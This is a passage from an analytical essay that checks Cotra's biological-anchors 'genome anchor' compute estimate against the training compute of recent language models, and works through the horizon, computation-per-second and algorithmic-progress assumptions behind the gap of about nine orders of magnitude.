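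DeepMind's equation also predicts that going from 160 billion to 15 trillion tokens would remove about 40% of the avoidable error, the part above E. Even unlimited text would only make an 8-billion-parameter model as good as a compute-optimal model of about 58 billion parameters, because more data does not shrink the term A / P^a. Karpathy was more optimistic. He took Meta's result as a sign that most language models of the time were undertrained by a factor of perhaps 100 to 1,000 or more, meaning that their developers stopped training long before the models reached their best performance, as The Decoder reported in *Current LLMs "undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more"*.

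Overtraining narrows the gap with Cotra's estimate. A compute-optimal run for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP, 11.6 orders of magnitude below her estimate of 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

### Models closer to the size of the genome

Developers have also trained models much closer in size to the genome anchor's 750 million parameters, mostly to run on phones and laptops, and they tend to overtrain these even more.

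Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model in Alibaba's series, is one of the closest matches. Alibaba trained it on the same 36 trillion tokens as the others, or about 60,000 tokens per parameter, which took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The next size up, Qwen3 1.7B, took 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

Two sources give token counts for other models in this range. *How Small Can 6G Reason?* (2026), which compares small models for use in mobile networks, includes one with about a billion parameters that combines attention with convolution, which takes less computation to mix information from nearby tokens. Its developer trained it on 28 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 300 million parameters that fits in 173 megabytes when stored at four bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the space the human genome would take up. Its pre-training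 used about 4.1 trillion tokens, or 7.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude below 3 × 10^33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 4,400 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.0 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,000 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 9.9 |
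| Attention-and-convolution model | about 1 billion | 28 trillion | 28,000 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 10.4 |
| MNN-Pocket-0.3B | 0.3 billion | 4.1 trillion | 14,000 | 7.4 × 10^21 | 11.6 |

Google's Gemma 3 1B is also in this size range. Training a billion-parameter model takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP per trillion tokens, so Gemma 3 1B would have to train on 120 trillion tokens to use as much compute as Llama 3 8B.

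The gap therefore grows as the models get closer to the size of the genome. At 600 million parameters it is more than ten orders of magnitude, even though Alibaba used about 3,000 times the compute-optimal number of tokens. A compute-optimal run for a model with 750 million parameters would take 7 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 13.6 orders of magnitude below Cotra's median.

### What the count leaves out

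These figures cover only pre-training. Developers also use compute for post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through problems, and many small models depend on earlier computation by larger models.

Post-training usually adds little to the training compute of models this size. LG reported using 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP to turn its 7.8-billion-parameter EXAONE 3.5 into a reasoning model, EXAONE Deep, which is 0.4% of the 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP it reported for pre-training. OpenAI's reinforcement learning for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, added less than 2% to the compute of GPT-3.

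Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", is harder to account for. Alibaba fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to match the probabilities that a larger Qwen3 model assigned to each possible next token. The teacher was either a 32-billion-parameter model or the 235-billion-parameter flagship, which uses only 22 billion of its parameters on any one token. Distillation took about a tenth of the GPU-hours of the full post-training process that Alibaba used for its largest models, but the teachers had to be trained first. By the same rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, counting only the parameters in use, pre-training took about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter model and 4.8 × 10^24 for the flagship. Adding both to Qwen3 8B's own run gives 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about seven and a half times the compute of that run alone.

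Meta similarly used its 405-billion-parameter flagship to improve the smaller Llama 3.1 models, including the 8B, in post-training before their release in July 2024. The original Llama 3 8B did not benefit, because Meta released it in April, while still training the flagship. Training the flagship took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 50 times as much as training Llama 3.1 8B.

Training compute also leaves out the compute used to produce synthetic data. Alibaba used its older Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, exercises and code for the Qwen3 corpus, and to extract and clean up trillions more from scanned documents. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so if Alibaba used a model with 72 billion parameters, the largest in the open Qwen2.5 series, each trillion tokens would have taken 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8% of Qwen3 8B's training compute. The whole Qwen3 series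 used this data, not just the 8B model.

The experiments that come before a final run can cost more than the run itself. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. If Meta and Alibaba spent in similar proportions, their full research cost would be roughly four to ten times that of the final runs. The multiple for FLOP is probably lower, since experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Some individual tests were small. To judge whether a new dataset was useful, Meta took a half-trained copy of Llama 3 8B and trained it on another 40 billion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.3% of the full run.

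Cotra also estimated a training run rather than a whole research programme, so it is reasonable to leave experiments out of the comparison. Including them would not close the gap anyway. Adding all the training compute of the 405-billion-parameter flagship to that of Llama 3.1 8B, then multiplying the total by ten for experiments, gives about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. This greatly overstates the compute needed for the small model, since Meta built the flagship for its own sake, and it is still nearly seven orders of magnitude below the genome anchor's median.

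## Which assumptions make up the gap

Cotra's median for the genome anchor, 3 × 10^33 FLOP, is 4.2 billion times the 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP that Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. Each total is the computation per subjective second multiplied by the number of subjective seconds in the training run. The anchor assumes about 40,000 times as much computation per subjective second as Llama 3 8B used, and about 100,000 times as many subjective seconds.

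### Computation and experience

Meta counted its training data in tokens, so the comparison needs a conversion. At three to four words a second, and about one and a third tokens a word, one subjective second is between four and a little over five tokens. At five, and with the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, Llama 3 8B's training run works out as:

6 FLOP × 8.0 × 10^9 parameters × 5 tokens = 2.4 × 10^11 FLOP per subjective second

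15 × 10^12 tokens ÷ 5 = 3 × 10^12 subjective seconds

That is about 95,000 years of nonstop reading. The anchor uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, so its median estimate corresponds to 3 × 10^17 subjective seconds, or about 10 billion years.

| Quantity | Llama 3 8B | Genome anchor | Anchor ÷ Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^33 | 4.2 × 10^9 |
| **Computation:** FLOP per subjective second | 2.4 × 10^11 | 10^16 | 4.2 × 10^4 |
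| **Experience:** subjective seconds of training | 3 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^33 ÷ 10^16 = 3 × 10^17 | 1.0 × 10^5 |
| Parameters | 8.0 × 10^9 | 7.5 × 10^8 | 0.094 |
| FLOP per parameter per subjective second | 2.4 × 10^11 ÷ 8.0 × 10^9 = 30 | 10^16 ÷ 7.5 × 10^8 = 1.3 × 10^7 | 4.4 × 10^5 |
| Subjective seconds per parameter | 3 × 10^12 ÷ 8.0 × 10^9 = 375 | 3 × 10^17 ÷ 7.5 × 10^8 = 4 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^6 |

Cotra's computation factor of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second covers only running the model, while the 2.4 × 10^11 for Llama 3 8B also includes the backward pass, which makes up two thirds of it. Running Llama 3 8B for a subjective second takes 8 × 10^10 FLOP, 125,000 times less than Cotra's figure. Her formula, as written, has no separate term for a backward pass. If a transformative model needed one with the usual amount of computation, the anchor's median would triple to 9 × 10^33 FLOP and the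 gap would grow by half an order of magnitude.

Neither factor accounts for better algorithms, because both totals are in raw FLOP. Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute, which also includes algorithmic gains, has grown faster than Cotra forecast.

### The difference in parameter count narrows the gap

Llama 3 8B has 10.7 times as many parameters as the anchor assumes, and this mismatch makes the gap smaller than it would otherwise be.

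Llama 3 8B had 375 subjective seconds of training data per parameter, or just over six minutes. The anchor assumes 4 × 10^8 seconds, or nearly 13 years, which is about 1.1 million times as much. Llama has more parameters, so the gap in total experience is smaller, at 100,000-fold. For the same reason, the gap in computation is 440,000-fold per parameter but 42,000-fold for the whole network.

The model's larger size therefore narrows the gap by a factor of 10.7 twice, or about 114 in total. If Meta had trained a network with 750 million parameters on the same number of tokens per parameter, the run would have taken 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP, and the anchor's median would be 470 billion times that.

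There is some evidence that parameter count is the wrong measure of size for a network that does so much computation with each parameter. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, the full paper on the reinforcement learning experiments mentioned earlier, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) compared networks enlarged by adding layers with networks enlarged by widening each layer. The best parameter count for a given budget looked quite different for the two groups, but the best size looked much more similar when measured in FLOP per forward pass. They suggested using that measure to compare networks with very different amounts of computation per parameter.

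The evidence is thin, since much of the difference came from leaving one large layer out of the count for the deeper networks. But if data requirements did follow computation, the genome anchor would need as much data as an ordinary network with 3 × 10^14 parameters, which is 400,000 times the anchor's own parameter count. Raising 400,000 to the power of 0.8 gives about 30,000 times as much data. The median would rise to roughly 10^38 FLOP, the same as for the long-horizon neural network anchor, and the genome's small size would no longer save any compute.

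### Fewer examples, each far longer

The 100,000-fold difference in experience is the net result of two differences that partly cancel. A language model gets feedback on every token it predicts, so one can treat each token as a data point that lasts a fifth of a subjective second. By that count, Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion data points. The anchor's median implies about 1.8 billion, each lasting five and a half subjective years. The anchor therefore has 8,500 times fewer data points, but each is about 850 million times longer, which makes its total experience 100,000 times greater (850 million divided by 8,500).

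The counts change if a data point is a whole training sequence. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on sequences of 8,192 tokens, each of which takes about 27 minutes to read. The 15 trillion training tokens make 1.8 billion sequences, coincidentally the same as the anchor's number of data points. The entire factor would then come from the time per data point, which is 27 minutes for Llama 3 8B and five and a half years for the anchor.

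Cotra's definition fits the token count better. She thought the horizon for learning to write grammatical and vaguely sensible English was probably closer to one token than to several minutes, even if the model would later handle whole customer service calls.

### Changing one input at a time

Putting values like those of Meta's Llama into Cotra's genome anchor formula shows how much each assumption affects her estimate. The table starts from her median and changes the computation per subjective second to 2.4 × 10^11 FLOP, the horizon to 32 subjective seconds (her median for the short-horizon neural network anchor), and the parameter count to 8 billion.

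| Inputs changed | Calculation | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to Llama 3 8B's actual run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3 × 10^33 | 4.2 billion times |
| Parameters | 3 × 10^33 × 10.7^0.8 | 2 × 10^34 | 28 billion times |
| Computation | 3 × 10^33 × (2.4 × 10^11 ÷ 10^16) | 7 × 10^28 | 100,000 times |
| Horizon | 3 × 10^33 × (32 ÷ 1.7 × 10^8) | 6 × 10^26 | 780 times |
| Computation and horizon | 3 × 10^33 × both ratios | 1.4 × 10^22 | 1/53 |
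| All three | 1.4 × 10^22 × 10.7^0.8 | 9 × 10^22 | 1/8 |

The horizon contributes most to the gap. Shortening it from five and a half years to 32 seconds lowers the estimate by 6.7 orders of magnitude, while using Llama's computation lowers it by 4.6. Neither change closes the gap by itself. At Cotra's 2020 price of a dollar for 10^17 FLOP, a run with Llama's computation and the long horizon would cost about $700 billion. A run with the anchor's computation and the short horizon would cost about $6 billion and use around 15 times the compute of Meta's 405-billion-parameter flagship.

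The computation row also slightly favors the anchor, because it assumes that a 750-million-parameter network does as much computation as one with 8 billion parameters. At 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, an ordinary 750-million-parameter network would need about 7 × 10^27 FLOP with the long horizon.

With both changes, the formula gives 53 times less compute than Meta actually used, because it assumes much less data. At 32 seconds each, 1.8 billion data points would take about 1,800 years to read, compared with 95,000 years for Llama's training data. Some of the difference arises because Llama is larger and would need more data points, but after adjusting for this the formula still gives only an eighth of the actual compute.

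Most of that remaining difference comes from overtraining. With Llama's computation and parameter count, the formula matches Meta's run at a horizon of about four minutes and a compute-optimal run of 160 billion tokens at just under three seconds. Both horizons lie within Cotra's short range of 1 to 1,000 seconds. This is a weak check because the horizon is fitted to make the totals agree. Still, it suggests that the formula can describe ordinary language models and that the gap comes from the inputs.

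### Whether compute grows in proportion to the horizon

The calculation with a 32-second horizon assumes that cutting the horizon a millionfold cuts the compute a millionfold. Hilton and colleagues tested this assumption on a small scale. They used reinforcement learning to train networks to label handwritten digits, with a reward for each correct answer. The task has no delay between an action and its reward, so they simulated one by making the training algorithm credit each reward to a longer series of earlier answers. They varied the horizon from 1 to 256 steps and counted how many steps of practice the network needed to reach 99% accuracy.

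Their theory predicted that the amount of practice needed to average out the noise in training would follow

practice needed ≈ A + B × h

where h is the horizon, A is the practice the task would take even with immediate feedback, and B is the extra practice for each step added to the horizon. The measurements were close to such a straight line, although the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks.

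Cotra's formula has only a term proportional to the horizon. This is a good approximation when the horizon is so long that the fixed term, A, hardly matters, but Hilton and colleagues did not know whether any realistic tasks have horizons that long. The constants in her formula mostly come from networks trained on short horizons, where A may account for nearly all the data. Multiplying that amount by the horizon treats all of it as if it grew with the horizon.

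Suppose A is 100 times B, with the horizon measured in subjective seconds. The amount of data would barely increase until the horizon reached a minute or two, and at five and a half years it would be about a hundredth of what the formula gives. The genome anchor's median would then be 3 × 10^31 FLOP, and the gap with Llama 3 8B would be two orders of magnitude smaller.

The experiment leaves out difficulties that could raise the estimate. Each digit was independent of the one before, so the network never had to explore or carry out a plan, and it received a reward at every step. Cotra's effective horizon is meant to cover rare and noisy rewards as well as delayed ones. The experiment also stopped at 256 steps, whereas the anchor's horizon is 170 million seconds.

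Comparisons between tasks cover a wider range, but it is still far too narrow. Hilton and colleagues found that a network playing a one-against-one version of Dota 2 needed about 2,000 times as much training as a network of the same size labelling digits with a horizon of one step. They thought differences in horizon might explain this but did not establish it. A factor of 2,000 is about three orders of magnitude, whereas the anchor's horizon is more than eight orders of magnitude longer than one second.

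*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that earlier studies, including the one discussed above, did not check whether their fitted laws could predict new results. It found that a rating based on chess's Elo system could be extrapolated to larger runs, but average reward, the usual measure, could not. It also argues against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary environments.

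The horizon may also change during a training run. Hilton and colleagues speculated that it grows as a network masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to those with slower feedback. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on training language models on multi-step tasks, similarly argues for matching episode length to the model's current ability instead of always using the maximum. If early training can use short episodes, later ones would have to be much longer to keep the average horizon at five and a half years, or the average would have to be lower.

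### How sensitive the split is

Changing the number of tokens in a subjective second moves compute from one factor to the other without affecting the total. Cotra's figures for GPT-3, 300 billion tokens in about 100 billion subjective seconds, imply three tokens per second instead of five. The table gives results for that rate, for a very fast reader at ten tokens per second, and for the rounded median of 10^33 FLOP that Epoch AI reports. It also includes Qwen3 8B.

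| Model and assumptions | Computation factor | Experience factor | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 5 tokens per second, median 3 × 10^33 | 42,000 | 100,000 | 4.2 billion |
| Llama 3 8B, 3 tokens per second, median 3 × 10^33 | 69,000 | 60,000 | 4.2 billion |
| Llama 3 8B, 10 tokens per second, median 3 × 10^33 | 21,000 | 200,000 | 4.2 billion |
| Llama 3 8B, 5 tokens per second, median 10^33 | 42,000 | 33,000 | 1.4 billion |
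| Qwen3 8B, 5 tokens per second, median 3 × 10^33 | 41,000 | 42,000 | 1.7 billion |

Each factor stays between about 20,000 and 200,000, so both matter under any of these assumptions, but which one is larger depends on the reading speed. The reading speed also has a modest effect on the recalculations. At three tokens per second, using Llama's computation in the formula gives 4 × 10^28 FLOP instead of 7 × 10^28, and using the short horizon as well gives 8 × 10^21 instead of 1.4 × 10^22. Starting from a median of 10^33 divides every result in the recalculation table by three.

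The ranges for the anchor's inputs matter much more than either choice. Carlsmith's range for the brain, with Cotra's tenfold allowance for less efficient architectures, runs from 10^14 to 10^18 FLOP per subjective second. With the bottom of that range and a one-year horizon, the shortest Cotra considered for the genome anchor, the estimate falls to about 5 × 10^30 FLOP. That is still 7 million times the training compute of Llama 3 8B, or almost seven orders of magnitude more. The two low values together therefore remove less than three of the 9.6 orders of magnitude in the original gap.

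### Must the model compute so much, and must its episodes last years?

The genome anchor requires a model that performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second on fewer than a billion parameters, or about 13 million FLOP per parameter per subjective second. Whether a transformative model must have such a high ratio is a question about architecture. Llama 3 8B performs about 10 FLOP per parameter per subjective second when it runs and 30 during training, both within the range of 0.1 to 1,000 that Cotra expected for ordinary networks running at human speed. Its training run therefore provides no evidence about how well a network with the genome anchor's ratio would learn.

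The other question is whether the model must learn from episodes lasting years. Hilton and colleagues provide some support for Cotra's premise that ordinary training is a poor substitute for human learning. They estimated that even an infinitely wide network would need 100 to 1,000 times as much Dota 2 practice as a person to reach the same level, but expected a smaller ratio for a network that had already learned useful skills elsewhere.

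But a model that needs long-term abilities might not need long episodes to acquire them. Cotra lists several ways around the problem:

- People could reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, much as parents praise a child for brushing their teeth.
- A model could learn short steps of reasoning, combine them into a long chain, and then learn to reproduce the result directly.
- Some skills could carry over from short problems to long ones, as the rules of arithmetic do.
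- When an action takes years to play out, the model might need to act only at the beginning, while a much cheaper simulation works out the consequences.

She thought such methods could plausibly shorten the horizon by two or three orders of magnitude for a transformative model. The same reduction would lower the genome anchor's median to between 3 × 10^30 and 3 × 10^31 FLOP, though she always kept that anchor at a horizon of years. She considered horizons of a few subjective minutes more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. With a four-minute horizon and the anchor's other inputs unchanged, the formula gives about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 6,000 times the compute used to train Llama 3 8B. The rest of the difference depends on how much computation the model has to do for each second of experience.

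## The reading that the estimate was far too high

Companies now get useful work out of models trained with less than a billionth of the compute Cotra estimated, and the simplest explanation is that her estimate was far too high. The horizon assumption alone accounts for 6.7 of the 9.6 orders of magnitude between her median and the training compute of Llama 3 8B, so the argument should start there.

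### Whether text prediction replaces long training episodes

Cotra chose a horizon of years because she expected that a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as quickly as a person does. GPT-3 had not shown that ability. Cotra observed that a person would understand the tasks GPT-3 performed from their descriptions alone and finish them in under a minute. As far as she knew, GPT-3 had done nothing that would require a person to learn something new or think for several minutes.

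In her report, she calls the rival view, that nearly all the compute would go into prediction, "short horizon training will dominate". On this view, a model learning to predict text builds up concepts that it can reuse for many other skills. Developers then need only a little extra training to bring it to human level on each skill, even one that would take a person months to learn.

Her example of an automated customer service agent follows this plan. The developer trains a language model on a large amount of web text, fine-tunes it on call transcripts, and then trains it to get better ratings for its answers from customers or supervisors. Chatbot developers have since used much the same sequence, and for models the size of Llama 3 8B the later stages usually add little compute.

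The resulting models can do tasks that take a person far longer than a minute. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and METR considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer for software tasks whose results are easy to check, though its author had expected it to be only about four times longer. If it is 20 times longer, a 16-hour horizon would become 320 hours, or eight working weeks.

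However, a model that can do a 16-hour task may not have learned to do it from short-horizon training. Developers now also train models with rewards on long, multi-step problems. At five tokens a second, an episode of 100,000 tokens lasts about five and a half subjective hours, well inside Cotra's medium range. If a transformative model needed mostly episodes of that length, her medium-horizon median of 8.8 hours would be a better input than 32 seconds, and the genome anchor's formula would give about 6 × 10^29 FLOP. That is 3.7 orders of magnitude below her estimate, compared with 6.7 for the short horizon.

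The short-horizon view can hold only if a few hundred very long examples are enough, or if skill at tasks lasting hours carries over to projects lasting years. If a developer set aside 1% of Llama 3 8B's 15 trillion training tokens for long episodes, those 150 billion tokens would cover about 8 million episodes of one subjective hour each. An episode of five and a half years, the genome anchor's typical length, would take about 850 million tokens. The same budget would therefore cover fewer than 200 such episodes, whereas the anchor's median implies 1.8 billion.

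Bees and mice give some reason to doubt that skill at short tasks carries over easily to long-range planning. They also learn from moment to moment, but they don't plan years ahead. If such planning followed easily from skill at short tasks, it would be surprising that they hadn't evolved it in hundreds of millions of years. But the comparison is only suggestive, since mice don't learn from internet text and may have little use for long-range plans. The long tasks that models now complete are evidence that the skill does carry over, though these tasks are still much shorter than the projects Cotra had in mind.

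Astral Codex Ten doubts that AI systems need horizons of years, since people can split most projects into shorter pieces. It cites AI Futures Project's guess that AI systems need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before they can seriously speed up their own development. That horizon is the length of task a system can do. If a training horizon of one month were also enough, the genome anchor's median would fall 65-fold, to about 5 × 10^31 FLOP.

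Cotra moved some way towards this view. By 2022 she had brought her median date for transformative AI forward to 2040. She had come to think that automating most AI research work would be enough to transform the world soon afterwards, and that models could do this work without being quick to learn unfamiliar skills. But she had not seen much evidence that developers could train human-like learning ability with less compute than she had thought. She therefore lowered her bar for a transformative model but kept about the same estimate of the compute needed for human-like learning ability, which is what the genome anchor estimates.

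### How much better algorithms lower the estimate

Cotra's estimate is for the algorithms of 2020. For the genome anchor, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every three years, up to a thousandfold reduction in total. That would lower the median to 3 × 10^30 FLOP by 2100.

Cotra's main evidence, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, was a 2020 study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the best network of 2019 needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet, a 2012 network, to reach the same accuracy, which means that the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can tune their methods directly on a narrow benchmark but can't do that for a transformative model until one exists. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in areas such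 as vision, language and movement. She acknowledged spending less time on this part of the forecast than on any other.

Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress with a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data on progress since 2020. Crox found that algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had expected about 1.3 times. The table applies several rates of progress to the genome anchor's median.

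| Rate of progress | Improvement per year | Improvement over five years | Genome anchor median after five years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 3 years, Cotra's assumption for the genome anchor | 1.26 times | 3.2 times | 9 × 10^32 |
| Astral Codex Ten's figure for Cotra's overall assumption | 1.3 times | 3.7 times | 8 × 10^32 |
| Halving every 16 months, as for image classifiers | 1.7 times | 13 times | 2 × 10^32 |
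| Epoch AI's data on progress since 2020 | 3 times | 240 times | 1.2 × 10^31 |

At the measured rate, algorithms would have reached the full thousandfold improvement by late 2026. Five years of progress at that rate removes 2.4 of the 9.6 orders of magnitude between the estimate and Llama 3 8B. Algorithms would have had to improve more than sixfold a year to remove four orders in five years, and about 84-fold a year to close the whole gap in that time.

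The measured rate of progress is uncertain, and small errors in it compound. Doubling every year gives a factor of 32 after five years, while quadrupling gives about 1,000. Astral Codex Ten says that apparent progress also varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for image classification, while many remained for the hardest problems in AI.

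It is also unclear whether progress on language models would help train the model in the genome anchor. Better methods for training a model to predict text might do little for a network that reuses each parameter millions of times a second and learns from episodes lasting years. Training for such a network might instead improve faster than it has for language models, because researchers have barely worked on it. Nobody has measured progress on this kind of training.

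Astral Codex Ten attributes Cotra's late dates much more to her estimate of algorithmic progress than to her anchors. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model put the median date for human-level AI at 2043. When Crox reran it with Epoch AI's numbers, the median moved to 2030. The review also finds that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, would barely have changed the forecast. These findings support a large correction to the date at which companies could afford a transformative model, but they give much less support to the claim that the compute requirement for 2020 was wrong by a factor of billions.

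In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the method while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. An overestimate matters less if the purpose is to bound the date. If companies could afford even an inflated requirement within a few decades, they could afford the lower true requirement sooner.

### What the largest training runs can test

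Llama 3 8B is a poor test of how much compute a transformative model needs, because Meta designed it to be cheap to run. The largest models are a better test. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, in the largest training run Epoch knows of. That is about 700 times the compute of Llama 3 8B but still 6.8 orders of magnitude below the genome anchor's median.

The record is not very recent. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question on whether anyone would pass 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, already cited the Grok 4 figure, and Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in mid-2026. Companies often keep the compute of their best models secret, so someone may already have passed the record. Unofficial guesses for the largest models of 2026 are a little above 10^27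 FLOP, which would leave a gap of about 6.4 orders of magnitude.

Estimates of training compute for individual models can be rough. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 but labels the figure "Speculative", with a likely range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. An error of that size hardly affects the comparison with the genome anchor's estimate.

The date of the run matters more, because Grok 4 benefited from five years of better algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year, 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020. On this basis, Grok 4 falls only 4.4 orders of magnitude short of Cotra's median.

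This adjustment also limits how much too high Cotra's estimate could have been. Nothing like the tenfold rise in economic growth that she associated with transformative AI has happened. If a run worth 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP at 2020 efficiency did not produce a transformative model, the 2020 requirement was probably higher than that, at least for the kinds of network that companies train. Her median would then be too high by a factor of at most 25,000, rather than several billion. This limit is not firm, because her definition gives a model about four years to show its full effect on the economy and the threefold rate is uncertain.

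The corrections for the short horizon and for faster algorithms can't both be fully right. With a 32-second horizon, the genome anchor's formula gives 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and algorithms 240 times as efficient would reduce that to about 2.3 × 10^24. This is a little more than Alibaba used for Qwen3 8B, and Grok 4 used over 200 times as much. If both corrections were right, and compute of the usual kind were enough, somebody should have trained a transformative model by now. Either one of the corrections is too large, or the calculation depends on the genome anchor's unusual architecture, which neither company used.

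Astral Codex Ten reports that compute and algorithms together improved about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Cotra expected. If that rate continues, the largest run would grow from Grok 4's 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, at 2020 efficiency, by late 2029. A transformative model well before then would be evidence that the genome anchor's figure was too high, even if its developers used an ordinary network.

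### What the models can do for their size

The capabilities of current models are better evidence for a lower requirement than their training compute alone. Cotra recognised in 2020 that her framework implied the models of the day should be substantially less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, if computation were a good guide to ability. She thought this was not obviously inconsistent with what she saw.

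Cotra's assumption about the compute needed to run a transformative model is harder to reconcile with later models. She put a mouse's brain at about 10^12 FLOP per second. Llama 3 8B runs on about 8 × 10^10 FLOP per subjective second, a twelfth of her figure for the mouse, and answers two thirds of the questions on MMLU correctly. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model uses about 4 × 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, four times the mouse figure and 2,500 times less than she assumed for a transformative model.

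A transformative model might need far less than 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. If 10^13 were enough, the genome anchor's median would fall to 3 × 10^30 FLOP, even with a horizon of years. Algorithms 240 times better would lower it further to about 10^28 FLOP, only 25 times the compute of Grok 4. This version of the argument does not assume that text prediction removes the need for long horizons, and it does not imply that somebody should already have trained a transformative model.

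The comparison with animals is weak, though. Natural selection shaped mice to find food and avoid predators, and nobody knows how well a brain of that size would answer exam questions if selection had favoured that. Llama 3 8B also trained on the equivalent of 95,000 years of reading, so its knowledge may come more from the amount of data than from efficient computation. Cotra's requirement was for the ability to do the hardest parts of science and engineering, and a model could be very good at exams without it.

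More training compute does not always make a better model, either. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but assessors did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements.

### The compute levels that Cotra had already discounted

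Years before Meta trained Llama 3 8B, Cotra argued that so little compute was unlikely to be enough for a transformative model, because some company would probably have trained one already. DeepMind had spent only about $1 million on AlphaStar, which took about 10^23 FLOP, and large companies could have afforded much more.

She used this argument to discount each anchor's probability distribution. She removed all the probability below 10^23 FLOP and left everything above 10^27 FLOP unchanged. In between, the share she kept rose steadily with each factor of ten, from about a quarter at 10^24 FLOP to half at 10^25 and three quarters at 10^26. She then rescaled the distribution to add up to 100%. At her 2020 price, 10^27 FLOP would have cost $10 billion.

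The discount removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon neural network anchor's. The genome anchor lost less than 5%, because it had assigned so little probability to such small amounts of compute. The genome anchor therefore predicted that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with 10^24 FLOP would not be transformative. The gap of nine orders of magnitude counts against the estimate only to the extent that such models are more capable than Cotra expected.

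The best reason to take 10^24 FLOP seriously is the lifetime anchor. By Cotra's central estimate, a human brain also computes this much by age 32, which is enough for a person to learn to do science, given what evolution supplied beforehand. Cotra still thought a model would need more, because GPT-3 had already processed about a hundred lifetimes of reading without becoming transformative, and babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She also thought training was more like manufacturing an artefact than running it, and human manufacturing compares especially badly with nature's.

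In 2022, one commenter no longer accepted the discount on the lifetime anchor. Google's language model PaLM, which appeared that year, had 540 billion parameters and took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The commenter thought such models were so capable that a different training method might achieve much more with the same data and compute. On that view, the lack of a transformative model showed only that nobody had found the right algorithm, not that 10^24 FLOP was too little.

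If that is right, it mostly supports the lifetime anchor. Restoring the discounted probability would barely change the genome anchor's median. The larger training runs since then have also made low requirements less likely for existing methods. Grok 4 used 500 times the brain's lifetime computation, equivalent at 2020 efficiency to more than the 10^28 FLOP that Cotra settled on as the lifetime anchor's median. Repeating her discount today would remove probability from requirements up to about 10^29 FLOP or beyond, and would slightly raise the genome anchor's median for 2020 algorithms.

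## The reading that the two numbers describe different networks

The low training compute of Llama 3 8B is evidence against Cotra's estimate only if the model is an example of the kind of network whose training compute she was estimating. There is a good case that it isn't, because the two have roughly similar numbers of parameters but those parameters have different functions.

### A recipe for a brain and the brain itself

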